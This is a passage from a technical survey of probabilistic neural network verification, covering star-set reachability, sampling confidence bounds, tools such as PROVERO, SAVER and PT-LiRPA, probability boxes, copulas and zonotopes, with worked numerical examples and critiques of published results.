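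The mode first trains a simpler network to imitate the original. It then compares the two on a fresh random sample, called the calibration set, and uses the errors to enlarge the simpler network's reachable set. The enlarged set is an ordinary star, and the mode finally checks whether it intersects the unsafe region. In the published test, the output for a new random input is guaranteed to lie inside the star with probability at least 99.9%. This guarantee holds with at least 99.9% confidence over the choice of the calibration set.

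If the star avoids the unsafe region, the violation probability is therefore at most 0.1% with the same confidence. This is only an upper limit, and it holds only with that confidence, whereas ProbStar aims to compute the probability itself. NNV3's mode can handle much larger networks, because the computation it needs depends on how long the network takes to run, not on the number of unstable neurons. Tumlin and colleagues tried it on three of the 72 properties in a benchmark for TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. The mode verified all three in 111 to 132 seconds each, using 9,230 calibration inputs per property.

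Running TinyYOLO directly on random inputs would support the same limit with fewer inputs. If none of 6,905 random inputs produces a violation, the violation probability is at most 0.1% with 99.9% confidence. With the star, however, one can check several properties under a single guarantee.

### How far the exact method reaches

The number of regions remains the main obstacle. When Tumlin and colleagues ran worst-case verification, which requires no integration, with NNV3's exact stars and a 15-minute limit, it timed out on 9 of 20 ACAS Xu problems for property 3 and 8 of 20 for property 4. A relaxed version took less than a second on average but left seven problems undecided for property 3 and eight for property 4. Raising ProbStar's threshold reduces the number of regions, but it can make the bounds too wide to be useful, as in the rocket-landing tests.

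Activation functions must be piecewise linear, because a curved function such as the sigmoid turns a star into a curved set, which is not a star. StarV supports only worst-case verification for curved functions. Li and colleagues describe ProbStar as limited to ReLU networks, but StarV now also computes probabilities for leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor, and for functions that cut off values above and below fixed limits. These cutoff functions have two corners, so each can split a star into three. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) treats the unit step and the hard sigmoid in a similar way for worst-case verification. Its exact analysis of property 2 on the ACAS Xu networks, which use only ReLUs, timed out on three of them.

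Like BaB-prob, ProbStar has difficulty integrating over polytopes. In two dimensions, as in the triangle above, an ordinary one-dimensional integral is enough. An ACAS Xu star is a five-dimensional polytope with up to 300 constraints from its neurons, plus those of the input box and the property. Standard programs for such integrals evaluate the density at random or evenly spread points and return an estimated error, not a guaranteed one. The exact mode therefore finds the regions exactly, apart from rounding, but its final probability is an estimate. Sound bounds would require guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of each polytope. These could come, for instance, from boxes packed inside the polytope and boxes covering it, but the number of boxes again grows quickly with the dimension.

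For images, both the dimension and the number of constraints may reach the hundreds or thousands. StarV's published image results are all from worst-case verification. In one, it verified VGG16, a large image classifier, with up to 3,000 pixels varying by a tiny amount. That result needed no integration, because a worst-case proof only has to show that no point of the star is unsafe.

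## Sampling with a stated confidence

Running the network on random inputs and counting violations, which earlier sections used as a baseline for several methods, supports a claim about the violation probability with a stated confidence. The number of inputs needed depends on how small a violation probability one wants to claim, but not on the size of the network. Several tools try to improve on this baseline, but some need more samples for the same claim or rely on further assumptions.

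### What a count proves

Draw n independent inputs from the stated distribution, and let p̂ be the fraction that violate the property. Let V be 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that V has mean p. For any t > 0, Markov's inequality applied to exp(tn(p̂ − p)) gives

P(p̂ − p ≥ h) ≤ exp(−tnh) · E[exp(t(V − p))]ⁿ.

The power n appears because the inputs are independent. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that this expected value is at most exp(t²/8) for any variable confined to an interval of length 1. The best t is then 4h, and the bound becomes exp(−2nh²). Errors in the other direction obey the same bound, so

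P(|p̂ − p| ≥ h) ≤ 2 exp(−2nh²).

With 1,000 inputs, the right side equals 5% at h = 0.043, which gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.043. In the two-neuron example, a typical sample of 1,000 contains 79 violations, so the interval is 0.036 to 0.122. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a narrower interval of 0.063 to 0.097.

When violations are rare, a different rule needs far fewer samples. If the violation probability were above q, all n sampled inputs would be safe with probability less than (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this bound to 5% gives n ≈ 3/q, so about 3 million samples without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality would need 1.8 trillion samples to estimate that probability to within one in a million. If one of the 3 million samples is a violation, the 95% upper limit rises to 1.6 in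 a million.

The tester must fix n in advance and report every attempt. A network that violates the property once in a million inputs passes the test 5% of the time, so someone who runs the test 14 times without disclosing it has about an even chance of getting at least one pass.

No method that uses only the outputs for n random inputs can do much better without further assumptions. Suppose all the outputs are safe and the method returns the bound p ≤ q. If somebody alters the network to give unsafe outputs on a set of inputs with total probability just above q, the sample misses that set with probability about (1 − q)ⁿ. The method then returns the same bound, which is now false.

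### Large networks

Neither formula depends on the number of neurons or inputs, so a larger network only makes each run take longer. By contrast, the work of splitting into boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) study YOLO, the family of object detectors that includes TinyYOLO. They say that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for colour images of 640 × 640 pixels. Their method uses samples to find a region that contains nearly all outputs, and a solver then tries to prove that the network still detects the object for every output in that region. With 37,000 samples, they can claim with 98% confidence that random noise makes the network miss the object at most 2% of the time.

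By the rule for clean samples, 194 inputs without a failure would support the same claim. The region, like NNV3's star, can support claims about several objects at once, but 422 clean inputs would be enough for 100 such claims together.

### PROVERO's adaptive test

By 2020, sampling worked on networks far beyond the reach of the worst-case verifiers of the time. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presented PROVERO, which tests whether the fraction p of inputs on which a property fails is below a given threshold. The user chooses the threshold θ, a margin η and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO should answer yes if p ≤ θ and no if p > θ + η. The guarantee does not cover values in between.

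Distinguishing two candidate values of p takes few samples if they are far apart. PROVERO therefore begins with wide intervals on either side of the threshold and halves them until a test succeeds. For a threshold of 10%, a margin of 0.1% and an error probability of 1%, it needs 4,246 samples if the true probability is 30%. A single test between 10% and 10.1% would need about 4.6 million.

The early tests can also be wasted. In experiments on handwritten digits with a threshold of 0.01% and a margin of 0.1%, the median was 83,121 samples per image, which is the number PROVERO uses when every early test fails to decide. The early tests therefore decided nothing in at least half of the cases. Going straight to the last test would have taken about 19,000 samples. Because of the margin, a yes here shows only that p is at most 0.11%, and about 4,200 clean inputs would show that with the same 99%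 confidence.

Baluta and colleagues report using 687 times fewer samples than plain estimation, but their formula for plain estimation gives six times as many samples as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

They tested PROVERO on 38 networks, the largest with about 50 million hidden units. ERAN, a leading worst-case verifier of the period, timed out on all five large networks. On the digit networks, ERAN was inconclusive for more than half of the images once the perturbation exceeded 0.05, while PROVERO decided over 95% of those cases. The two tools check for different things, though, since PROVERO can return "yes" even when some inputs violate the property.

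Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker needs only one violation, but they argue that the density of violations is still informative. For each image, they found the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still certified a low density. Across images, this size had an average correlation of 0.86 with the size of the smallest perturbation that a standard attack needed. The correlation helps to rank images or networks by robustness, but it does not rule out an attack on any of them.

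### Sample sizes in SAVER

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) is a Python toolbox that computes how many samples are needed to support a claim with a stated confidence, and it offers two formulas for this number. It measures how far each output lies inside or outside the safe set.

The first formula uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It gives the same sample size as Hoeffding's inequality, but the error bound holds at every threshold at once, so the user can choose the size of the safe set after seeing the outputs. The resulting band around the observed distribution is a probability box with a stated confidence. With the second formula, from scenario optimisation, the user enlarges or shrinks the set until it just contains every sampled output.

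For a probability of 99.9% and a confidence of 99.9%, the second formula requires 12,510 samples, although 6,905 are enough if none of them violates the property. The first requires 3.8 million, with an error of at most 0.001.

When SAVER resizes the set with the first formula, it leaves out that error. In one example, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway, guided by a network that uses noisy camera images. The network should keep the aircraft within 1 metre of the centreline with 90% probability. It failed to do so in a test with 381 simulations, so SAVER widened the limit to 1.9 metres, which contained 90% of the simulated positions. The sample size allows an error of 0.1, so the guarantee for the wider limit is only 80%.

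### Chernoff bounds with sampled averages

CC-Cert, which Pautov and five co-authors published in 2022, estimates how often a model fails when the attack is a random draw from some distribution. It uses the Chernoff bound, which takes account of how large an error is as well as how often it occurs. If Z measures the change in the output and a failure requires Z ≥ d, then for any t > 0

P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(td).

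The expected value on the right is unknown, so CC-Cert estimates it from samples.

In the two-neuron example, we can compute the expected value exactly and apply the same bound to the output y. For threshold 3, the best t gives 0.420, which is worse than Cantelli's inequality. For threshold 10, the best t gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, only 13 times the true probability. At that t, however, about nine tenths of the expected value comes from outputs above 7.4, which only one input in 10,000 produces. A small sample will usually miss these inputs and give too low an average, so the "bound" may fall below the true probability. A valid confidence statement must also allow for the error in the average, which again requires many samples or an assumption about the tail.

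### Safe regions found by sampling

Luca Marzari and four co-authors introduced ε-ProVe in 2024 to find the safe inputs, which a violation probability does not identify. Like PV, it splits the input space into boxes, but it classifies each box by sampling random points inside it. It keeps a box if all the sampled outputs are safe, discards it if all are unsafe, and otherwise splits it again, down to a minimum size ε.

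The clean-sample rule applies to each box separately. If 1,379 points sampled from a box are all clean, we have 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of the box is safe. With 10,000 boxes, about ten such statements could be wrong, but 3,216 clean points per box give 99.9% confidence in all of them together. The number of boxes is a bigger problem than the number of points per box, as it is for PV.

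RF-ProVe, a recent successor, generates candidate regions with an ensemble of randomised decision trees and refines them by further sampling. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) gives statistical guarantees on how pure the regions are and how much of the safe set they cover.

### PT-LiRPA: sampled ranges inside a verifier

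*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) combines sampling with bound propagation. In deep networks, the proven preactivation ranges used to build a linear relaxation are often much too wide. The paper's method, PT-LiRPA, replaces them with the smallest and largest values observed in a sample, then propagates linear bounds as usual. In a small example whose true minimum output is −33.0, this raises the lower bound from −42 to −34.4.

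The sampled range can be too narrow, so the verifier may miss a violation. In the two-neuron example with the extra neuron ReLU(y − 3), violations fill 0.033% of the square of half-width 1.501, so 1,000 points drawn uniformly from the square all miss them with probability 72%. When this happens, the extra neuron appears to be always off, PT-LiRPA replaces it with zero, and the verifier reports that the square is safe.

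Marzari and colleagues prove that, for this basic version, the final linear bound is correct on at least a fraction R of the input region's volume, with confidence ψ over the choice of samples. The remaining fraction may contain counterexamples, and the theorem does not limit how bad they are. For a network with 300 neurons, R = 99.9% and ψ = 99%, their formula requires about 3.1 million samples per neuron. Running the whole network on 4,603 inputs without a violation would support the same conclusion about safety.

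The proof also has a gap, because it uses a formula that covers only one end of a range instead of both. For a single neuron, a sample that should give 99% confidence gives only about 94%.

The benchmark runs use a second version, which is claimed to cover every input. It widens each range by a margin calculated from the gaps between the most extreme sampled values. This calculation relies on extreme value theory and on the assumption that the values thin out smoothly towards the true extreme. A narrow spike that no sample hits would not affect those gaps.

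The stated confidence of 99% is doubtful even under this assumption. If each margin fails with probability p′, the guaranteed confidence for m neurons is 1 − 2mp′. Marzari and colleagues report average margins of about 4% to 13% with p′ = 0.01, but with that p′ the guarantee for 1,024 neurons is negative. Reaching 99% would require a p′ about 2,000 times smaller, which makes the margins about 2,000 times wider. They say their verifier satisfies 1 − 2mp′ ≥ 99%, but it is hard to see how its ranges could then stay narrow. Each split of the problem also requires new samples, which add chances of error that the calculation leaves out.

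They added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN, a leading worst-case verifier, and ran it on problems from the 2022 and 2023 VNN-COMP competitions.

| Benchmark | Solved without PT-LiRPA | Solved with PT-LiRPA | Time without | Time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-input lattice networks | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 70 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
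| TinyImageNet, medium | 18 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

All eight additional answers were "safe", and a "safe" answer is wrong if the method missed a counterexample. They may well be correct, but nobody has confirmed them with a sound verifier.

### Certain bounds or samples

High-risk uses call for bounds that hold with certainty, because a confidence statement may be wrong. However, reducing that chance of error so that confidence rises from 95% to 99.9999999% takes only seven times as many clean samples. Making the claimed violation probability ten times smaller takes ten times as many, so sampling is a poor way to establish that violations are extremely rare.

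A worst-case proof can easily bound a very small probability in a small network. In the two-neuron example, y never exceeds 14 on the square of half-width 7, so the probability of exceeding 14 is at most 5 × 10⁻¹². Sampling would require almost 600 billion samples, with none above 14, to support the same claim at 95% confidence.

No such proof is currently available for a network like YOLO, so the practical choice is between a confidence statement and an estimate. Sampling also tests the deployed program itself. If the test uses the same hardware and software as the application, it includes the rounding errors that most sound methods ignore. Sampling requires only independent draws from the input distribution, not a formula for it. Like sound probability bounds, the result holds only for that distribution.

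Sampling only where a proof leaves the answer open, as in the section on abstract interpretation, helps even more when violations are rare. For threshold 10 in the two-neuron example, a proof covers the square of half-width 5, and only 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ of the probability lies outside it. Drawing 1,000 inputs from outside the square gives the violation probability to within 5 × 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence. About a quarter of those inputs are violations, whereas 1,000 inputs from the full distribution would almost certainly contain none.

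## When the input distribution is uncertain: probability boxes and belief structures

Nearly every result so far depends on an assumed input distribution. In the two-neuron example from the first section, raising both standard deviations from 1 to 1.2 raises the violation probability from 0.079 to 0.133. With the threshold at 10 instead of 3, the same change raises it from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 54. A more careful analysis of the network cannot reveal an error in the assumed distribution, because the network is the same in both cases. One can instead compute bounds that hold for a whole family of distributions.

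### How far a wrong distribution can move the answer

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. The set of violating inputs is such an event. If P is the assumed distribution, Q the true one and V the set of violating inputs, it follows at once that

|P(V) − Q(V)| ≤ the total variation distance between P and Q.

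This limit holds for every network and every property. For the two normal distributions above, the densities are equal on a circle of radius 1.54. The disc inside it has probability 0.697 under the narrower distribution and 0.563 under the wider one, so the distance is 0.133. (This distance equals the new violation probability only by coincidence.) With an initial violation probability of 0.079, the true one could therefore be anything between 0 and 0.213.

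At threshold 10, the limit allows a violation probability of up to 0.133, which is over 8,000 times the value for a standard deviation of 1.2. The limit is useless whenever the probability of interest is much smaller than the distance. It cannot be improved without further information, because the true distribution might have 0.133 less probability on safe inputs and 0.133 more on violating ones.

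A bound on the ratio of the densities is more useful for rare events. If the true density is nowhere more than c times the assumed one, the true violation probability is at most c times the computed one. Suppose we assume a standard deviation of 1.2 for each of two independent inputs and the truth is 1. Then c is 1.2² = 1.44, so the true probability is at most 1.44 times the computed one. If we assume 1 and the truth is 1.2, no such c exists, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails. Assuming too much noise is therefore safer than assuming too little, but c grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For an image with 784 independent pixels, it would be 1.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁶².

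### Where assumed distributions go wrong

People often fit a normal distribution to data that contain little information about the tails. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, resembles the normal distribution in the middle but has heavier tails. If both inputs of the two-neuron example independently follow this t distribution, the output exceeds 3 with probability 0.072, slightly less than for normal inputs. It exceeds 10 with probability 0.0007, about 2,500 times the probability for normal inputs.

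Conditions of use also change. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 2 during one hour in a thousand and 1 otherwise. The average probability of exceeding 10 is 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and almost all the violations happen in the noisy hours.

An attacker who always sends the same violating input replaces the distribution with a single point. The total variation distance from any continuous distribution is then 1, so the limit above allows every answer.

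Independence is perhaps the most common assumption, and the fairness problems of an earlier section show that it can settle the verdict by itself.

### The same classifiers under three populations

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, illustrate the difficulty with a small program that hires applicants from the top five colleges and those with enough years of experience relative to their college's rank. The program does not use ethnicity, but the population model adds 5 to the college rank of minority applicants, where a higher number means a lower-ranked college. FairSquare proves that the program hires minority applicants less than 0.9 times as often as others. Without this adjustment, both groups would have the same distribution of ranks and experience, and the ratio would be 1.

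The main experiment tested 13 income classifiers for demographic parity between the sexes, with a required ratio of 0.85. Albarghouthi and colleagues fitted three population models to the same data. In the first, all variables are independent. The second is a Bayesian network, in which some variables can depend on others, and the third adds an inequality between two of the variables.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) reports verdicts for all 39 combinations from VeriFair, a sampling tool run with an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. FairSquare timed out on four and gave the same verdicts as VeriFair on the other 35.

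| Classifiers | Independent variables | Bayesian network | Bayesian network with inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 decision trees, 4 support vector machines | fair | unfair | unfair |
| 2 decision trees, 1 support vector machine, 3 neural networks | fair | fair | fair |

The first column gives no information about the classifiers, because a classifier that ignores sex must treat men and women alike if sex is independent of everything else. Albarghouthi and colleagues call this model a trivial case and use it as a baseline. None of their five decision trees takes sex as an input, but three are unfair when the variables can depend on each other.

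Changing the population model reversed the verdict for seven of the 13 classifiers. VeriFair's error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ accounts only for unlucky samples from the chosen model, not for the choice of model.

### Probability boxes and sets with weights

A probability box, or p-box, describes an input by a lower and an upper cumulative distribution function, and represents every distribution whose cumulative distribution function lies between them. *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* (Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda) gives the example of a Gaussian whose mean and variance are known only to lie in certain ranges. Another is a sensor reading equal to an unknown value in some range plus random noise. If only the range of the input is known, the p-box contains every distribution on that range, including any an attacker might choose, and the analysis becomes an ordinary worst-case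 one.

For computation, a Dempster–Shafer structure replaces the p-box with a finite list of intervals, each with a probability. As in Monniaux's lists, the probability may lie anywhere within its interval and the intervals may overlap. Since the weights here are exact and add up to 1, they give bounds in both directions:

total weight of the intervals inside an event ≤ P(event) ≤ total weight of the intervals that touch it.

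For example, we can convert the p-box around all normal distributions with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1 and 1.2 into a list of four intervals by dividing the probability scale into quarters and finding the smallest and largest values that each quarter can contain. The intervals are −∞ to −0.67, −0.81 to 0, 0 to 0.81, and 0.67 to ∞, each with weight ¼. Only the last interval overlaps the region x > 1, and it also contains values below 1, so the probability that x > 1 is between 0 and 0.25. A longer list would narrow these bounds toward the p-box's own limits of 0.159 and 0.202.

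### The price of unknown dependence

A p-box describes a single variable. To add two variables, one must also know how they depend on each other or allow for every possible dependence, and allowing for every dependence takes a lot of computation.

Suppose that in the two-neuron example we know each hidden neuron's distribution but nothing about the dependence between them. For their sum to exceed 3, at least one neuron must exceed 1.5. Each does so with probability 0.144, so the violation probability is at most 0.289. This is the best upper bound possible from this information, because pairing the largest 28.9% of one neuron's values with the largest 28.9% of the other's in reverse order makes each of these sums at least 3. The best lower bound is 0.017, the probability that a given neuron exceeds 3.

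In reality the two neurons are independent, and the answer is 0.079. The next table compares the best possible bounds for different amounts of knowledge.

| What is known | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs are standard normal and independent | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Inputs lie in the p-box above and are independent | 0.079 | 0.133 |
| Inputs are standard normal, dependence unknown | 0.067 | 0.186 |
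| Inputs lie in the p-box, dependence unknown | 0.067 | 0.292 |
| Distribution of each hidden neuron, dependence unknown | 0.017 | 0.289 |

In this example, losing track of the dependence between the hidden neurons widens the bounds about five times as much as not knowing the standard deviations. The network and the joint distribution of its inputs together determine how the neurons depend on each other, so a good method should keep this information.

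### Carrying zonotopes through the layers

Eric Goubault and Sylvie Putot published a method in 2024 that keeps it. The method replaces intervals with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₘgₘ, with every εᵢ between −1 and 1,

where c is a centre and g₁, …, gₘ are fixed vectors. It is a star set whose coefficients range over a cube. For independent inputs, the analysis goes as follows:

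1. Turn each input's p-box into a list of weighted intervals. Every combination of one interval per input is a box, and its weight is the product of the intervals' weights.
2. Write each box as a zonotope with one coefficient per input.
3. At an affine layer, transform the centre and the vectors exactly, as for a star set.
4. At a ReLU whose preactivation z ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, let λ = u/(u − l) and replace the output with λz − λl/2 − (λl/2)ε, where ε is a new coefficient. This covers a band between two parallel lines that contains the ReLU. A ReLU with a fixed sign needs no relaxation.
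5. At the output, add up the weights of the zonotopes that lie inside the unsafe set to get a lower bound on the violation probability. The upper bound also includes those that merely touch it.

In the two-neuron example, take the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so that x₁ = ½ + ½ε₁ and x₂ = ½ + ½ε₂. The first preactivation is 1 + ½ε₁ + ½ε₂, which is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged. The second is ½ε₁ − ½ε₂, which ranges over [−1, 1]. With λ = ½, the second ReLU gives ¼ + ¼ε₁ − ¼ε₂ + ¼ε₃. The sum is

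y = 1.25 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃,

which ranges from 0 to 2.5. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 3, and the true range is 0 to 2. The zonotope does better than the intervals because both neurons share the coefficients ε₁ and ε₂, so the opposite effects of x₂ partly cancel.

Goubault and colleagues compare three ways of using Dempster–Shafer structures on a toy network whose second output is exactly y. The inputs are uniform on [−2, 2] and [−1, 1], and the event is y ≥ 2, which has probability 0.25. The interval method keeps a separate list of weighted intervals for each neuron. Probabilistic zonotopes use one zonotope for the whole input range and put the weights on its coefficients. The third column shows the method just described.

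| Intervals per input | Interval method | Probabilistic zonotope | One zonotope per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.05 to 0.52 | 0 to 0.76 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 to 0.502 | 0 to 0.751 | 0.25 to 0.251 |

Adding more intervals eventually hardly improves the interval method's bounds, because they are already close to the best possible when the dependence is unknown. Each hidden neuron exceeds 1 with probability ¼ and exceeds 2 with probability 1/16, so the argument of the last subsection gives 1/16 and ½ as those best possible bounds. The probabilistic zonotope is limited instead by relaxing each ReLU only once, over the whole input range.

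The third method's weakness is the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs, as with any grid. With two inputs and 1,000 intervals each, it analyses a million zonotopes, which took about three seconds.

### Results on ACAS Xu and the rocket lander

Goubault and colleagues also tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks with property 2, using 600,000 boxes per network. The gap between the bounds ranged from 0.020 to 0.136, after 40 to 52 seconds. ProbStar's approximate mode left gaps of 0.033 to 0.107 after 140 to 505 seconds. The zonotopes gave the smaller gap on only three of the nine networks, so their advantage was speed. The true difference in speed is probably larger, because ProbStar's figures come from its own paper and from a slightly faster computer with up to eight cores.

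On the rocket-landing networks, the zonotopes were faster and gave tighter upper bounds on the probability of a violation. Their upper bounds ranged from 0.0006 to 0.034 and took 69 to 84 seconds, while ProbStar's ranged from 0.016 to 0.105 and took 449 to 2,216 seconds. All four of the zonotopes' lower bounds were zero, so they could not show that any violation occurs.

The zonotope method also avoids ProbStar's numerical integration, because it only adds up the weights of boxes. On network 1-7, where ProbStar's exact and approximate results again contradict each other, the zonotope method proved in a quarter of a second that every input in the range of property 3 violates the property.

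Goubault and colleagues chose the number of intervals for each input by hand, and the running times don't include that work. On network 1-6, they also tried an automatic rule that refines the inputs that matter most until the gap is at most 0.05. The rule took 112 seconds and gave an upper bound of 0.028, while the hand-chosen numbers of intervals gave 0.020 in 46 seconds.

All these tests used precise, independent Gaussian inputs to allow comparison with ProbStar. They show that the method is competitive in this ordinary case, but they do not measure how much an imprecise input would widen its bounds on a network of this size.

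### Describing partial knowledge of dependence

Between independence and complete ignorance there are many intermediate cases. For example, one may know that two sensors tend to err in the same direction. Copulas describe dependence separately from the distributions of the single variables. By Sklar's theorem, any joint cumulative distribution function has the form

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

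where F₁, …, Fₙ belong to the single variables and C is the copula. Independence corresponds to C(u, v) = uv. Every copula of two variables lies between max(u + v − 1, 0) and min(u, v).

A copula determines the probability of any rectangle. Consider the event that two variables are both in their top quarter. Its probability is

C(1, 1) − C(¾, 1) − C(1, ¾) + C(¾, ¾) = C(¾, ¾) − ½,

which is 1/16 for independent variables. If the dependence is unknown, C(¾, ¾) can be anything from ½ to ¾, so the probability is between 0 and ¼. If we know that C(u, v) is at least uv, which is one way to say that the variables tend to move together, the range shrinks to between 1/16 and ¼.

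*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) applies this kind of knowledge to neural networks. An imprecise copula is a pair of functions that enclose the unknown copula. The weight of a combination of intervals is then also uncertain, so the paper uses interval belief structures, in which each weight has a lower and upper limit.

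At an affine layer, the method computes an output interval for every combination of one interval per input, using interval arithmetic. The rectangle formula, applied to the imprecise copula, bounds each combination's weight. The lower bound uses the lower function at the corners with a plus sign and the upper function at those with a minus sign. The method also records which combinations produced which output intervals. Summing the weights of these combinations gives an imprecise copula for the outputs, which the next layer can use.

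ReLUs send all negative values to 0, so 0 can have positive probability, and the copula is not unique at such a value. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues therefore merge all the intervals that reach zero or below into a single interval from 0 to their largest upper end. This is sound, but it could discard a lot of information in deep networks, where the intervals may be wide.

The output bounds hold for every combination of input distributions and dependence that fits the description. However, Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not implemented the method, so nobody knows how wide the bounds are on a benchmark. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and the lists also grow at every layer. With two neurons per layer and ten intervals for each input, a neuron's list could have 100 intervals after one layer, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three,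 unless one merges some. Goubault and colleagues have run a simpler version, with a precisely known copula, on the toy network.

### Sampling from a p-box

The set-based bounds may be wide because the uncertainty is large or because the method is loose, and it is impossible to tell which from the bounds alone. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) addresses this by passing samples through the network instead of sets. The samples are chosen to cover the input p-boxes. The paper proves that the outputs represent the output uncertainty accurately if the samples cover the p-boxes densely enough, and it gives error bounds.

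The method can therefore give guaranteed bounds only if it accounts for the error between samples. Otherwise, the bounds are only estimates and could be too narrow. In the two-neuron example, the output changes at most twice as fast as the input, so if every input is within 0.01 of a sample, every output is within 0.02 of a sample's output. If a sample's output is 2.97, all inputs within 0.01 of it are therefore safe, but if its output is 2.99, some of those inputs may be unsafe.

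Chwiałkowski and colleagues applied the method to ACAS Xu, both as a verifier and as a partial check on how loose the set-based bounds are. Dense coverings, like grids, require too many points, since 100 along each of the five ACAS Xu inputs already make ten billion.

### All distributions within a given distance

In distributionally robust verification, a guarantee must hold for every distribution in a family, often all those within some distance of a reference distribution. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* applies this approach to high-dimensional autonomous systems treated as black boxes. It argues that reachability analysis does not scale to such systems and that purely statistical methods depend too much on assumptions about how the samples arise, and it proposes an ensemble technique that draws on imprecise probability.

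The usefulness of such a guarantee depends on the choice of distance. The limit at the start of this section uses total variation. Another option is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.28 for the two normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 1.2. The worst distribution at that distance from the narrower one is the result of moving probability from the safe inputs closest to a violation to just across the boundary. In the two-neuron example with threshold 3, this affects all safe inputs within about 0.9 of a violation and raises the violation probability to 0.32.

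The next table gives the largest violation probability in three families, each just large enough to contain the normal distribution with standard deviation 1.2.

| Family | Threshold 3 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|
| p-box for standard deviations from 1 to 1.2, independent inputs | 0.133 | 0.000015 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.133 | 0.213 | 0.133 |
| 2-Wasserstein distance at most 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

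The p-box gives by far the best bound for rare violations because it limits the tails at every point, but this bound depends on assuming independence and normal tails. The Wasserstein family needs neither assumption, and it gives a better bound than total variation at threshold 10 because moving inputs that far adds a lot to the Wasserstein distance.

### What recorded inputs can support

The limits of a p-box can come, for example, from a sensor's specification or a record of past inputs. For a record, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the last section gives the limits. With 1,000 observations of each input in the two-neuron example, the true cumulative distribution functions of both inputs lie within 0.047 of the observed ones with joint 95% confidence. If the observed frequencies follow the standard normal distribution exactly and the inputs are independent, this p-box gives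 a violation probability between 0.02 and 0.21.

Running the network directly on 1,000 recorded inputs would typically give the narrower interval from the last section, 0.036 to 0.122, without assuming that the inputs are independent of each other. The direct test is therefore better when a joint record of all inputs exists. A p-box is more useful when the information about each input comes from a different source, or when only specifications are available.

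Neither approach can show from a short record that a violation is very rare. The p-box from 1,000 observations allows a probability of at least 0.047 beyond any value, however large. By the rule for clean samples, a claim about one-in-a-million inputs requires about 3 million observations. With fewer observations, the claim depends on an assumed shape for the tail.

A record also cannot certify a small total variation distance without further assumptions. Suppose each true input is picked at random from a billion points that were themselves drawn from a normal distribution. The total variation distance is then 1, but 1,000 observations would almost certainly look like normal ones. The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem, since the billion points lie close to where the normal distribution has its probability. But estimating it takes many observations when there are several inputs.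 With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, halving the distance that one can certify generally takes about 32 times as many observations. Even then, the result describes the conditions during recording, and the network may later operate under different ones.

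## Bayesian neural networks: random weights in place of random inputs

Limited data leave a network's weights uncertain, just as they leave the input distribution uncertain. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over the weights, whereas ordinary training gives each weight a single value. Verification can then aim to determine the probability that a network drawn from this distribution is safe. The methods below give guaranteed answers in principle, but the guarantees weaken quickly as the number of weights grows, and some published figures are too high.

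### Prior, posterior and approximation

Training starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the vector w of all weights. Bayes' rule combines it with p(D | w), the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The result, the posterior, has no closed formula for a neural network, so in practice one approximates it. Variational inference chooses a distribution q from a simple family to minimise some measure of its divergence from the posterior. The family usually consists of Gaussians with independent weights, so training finds one mean and one standard deviation per weight. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite list of weight vectors that resembles a sample from the posterior.

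### A safe draw or a safe average

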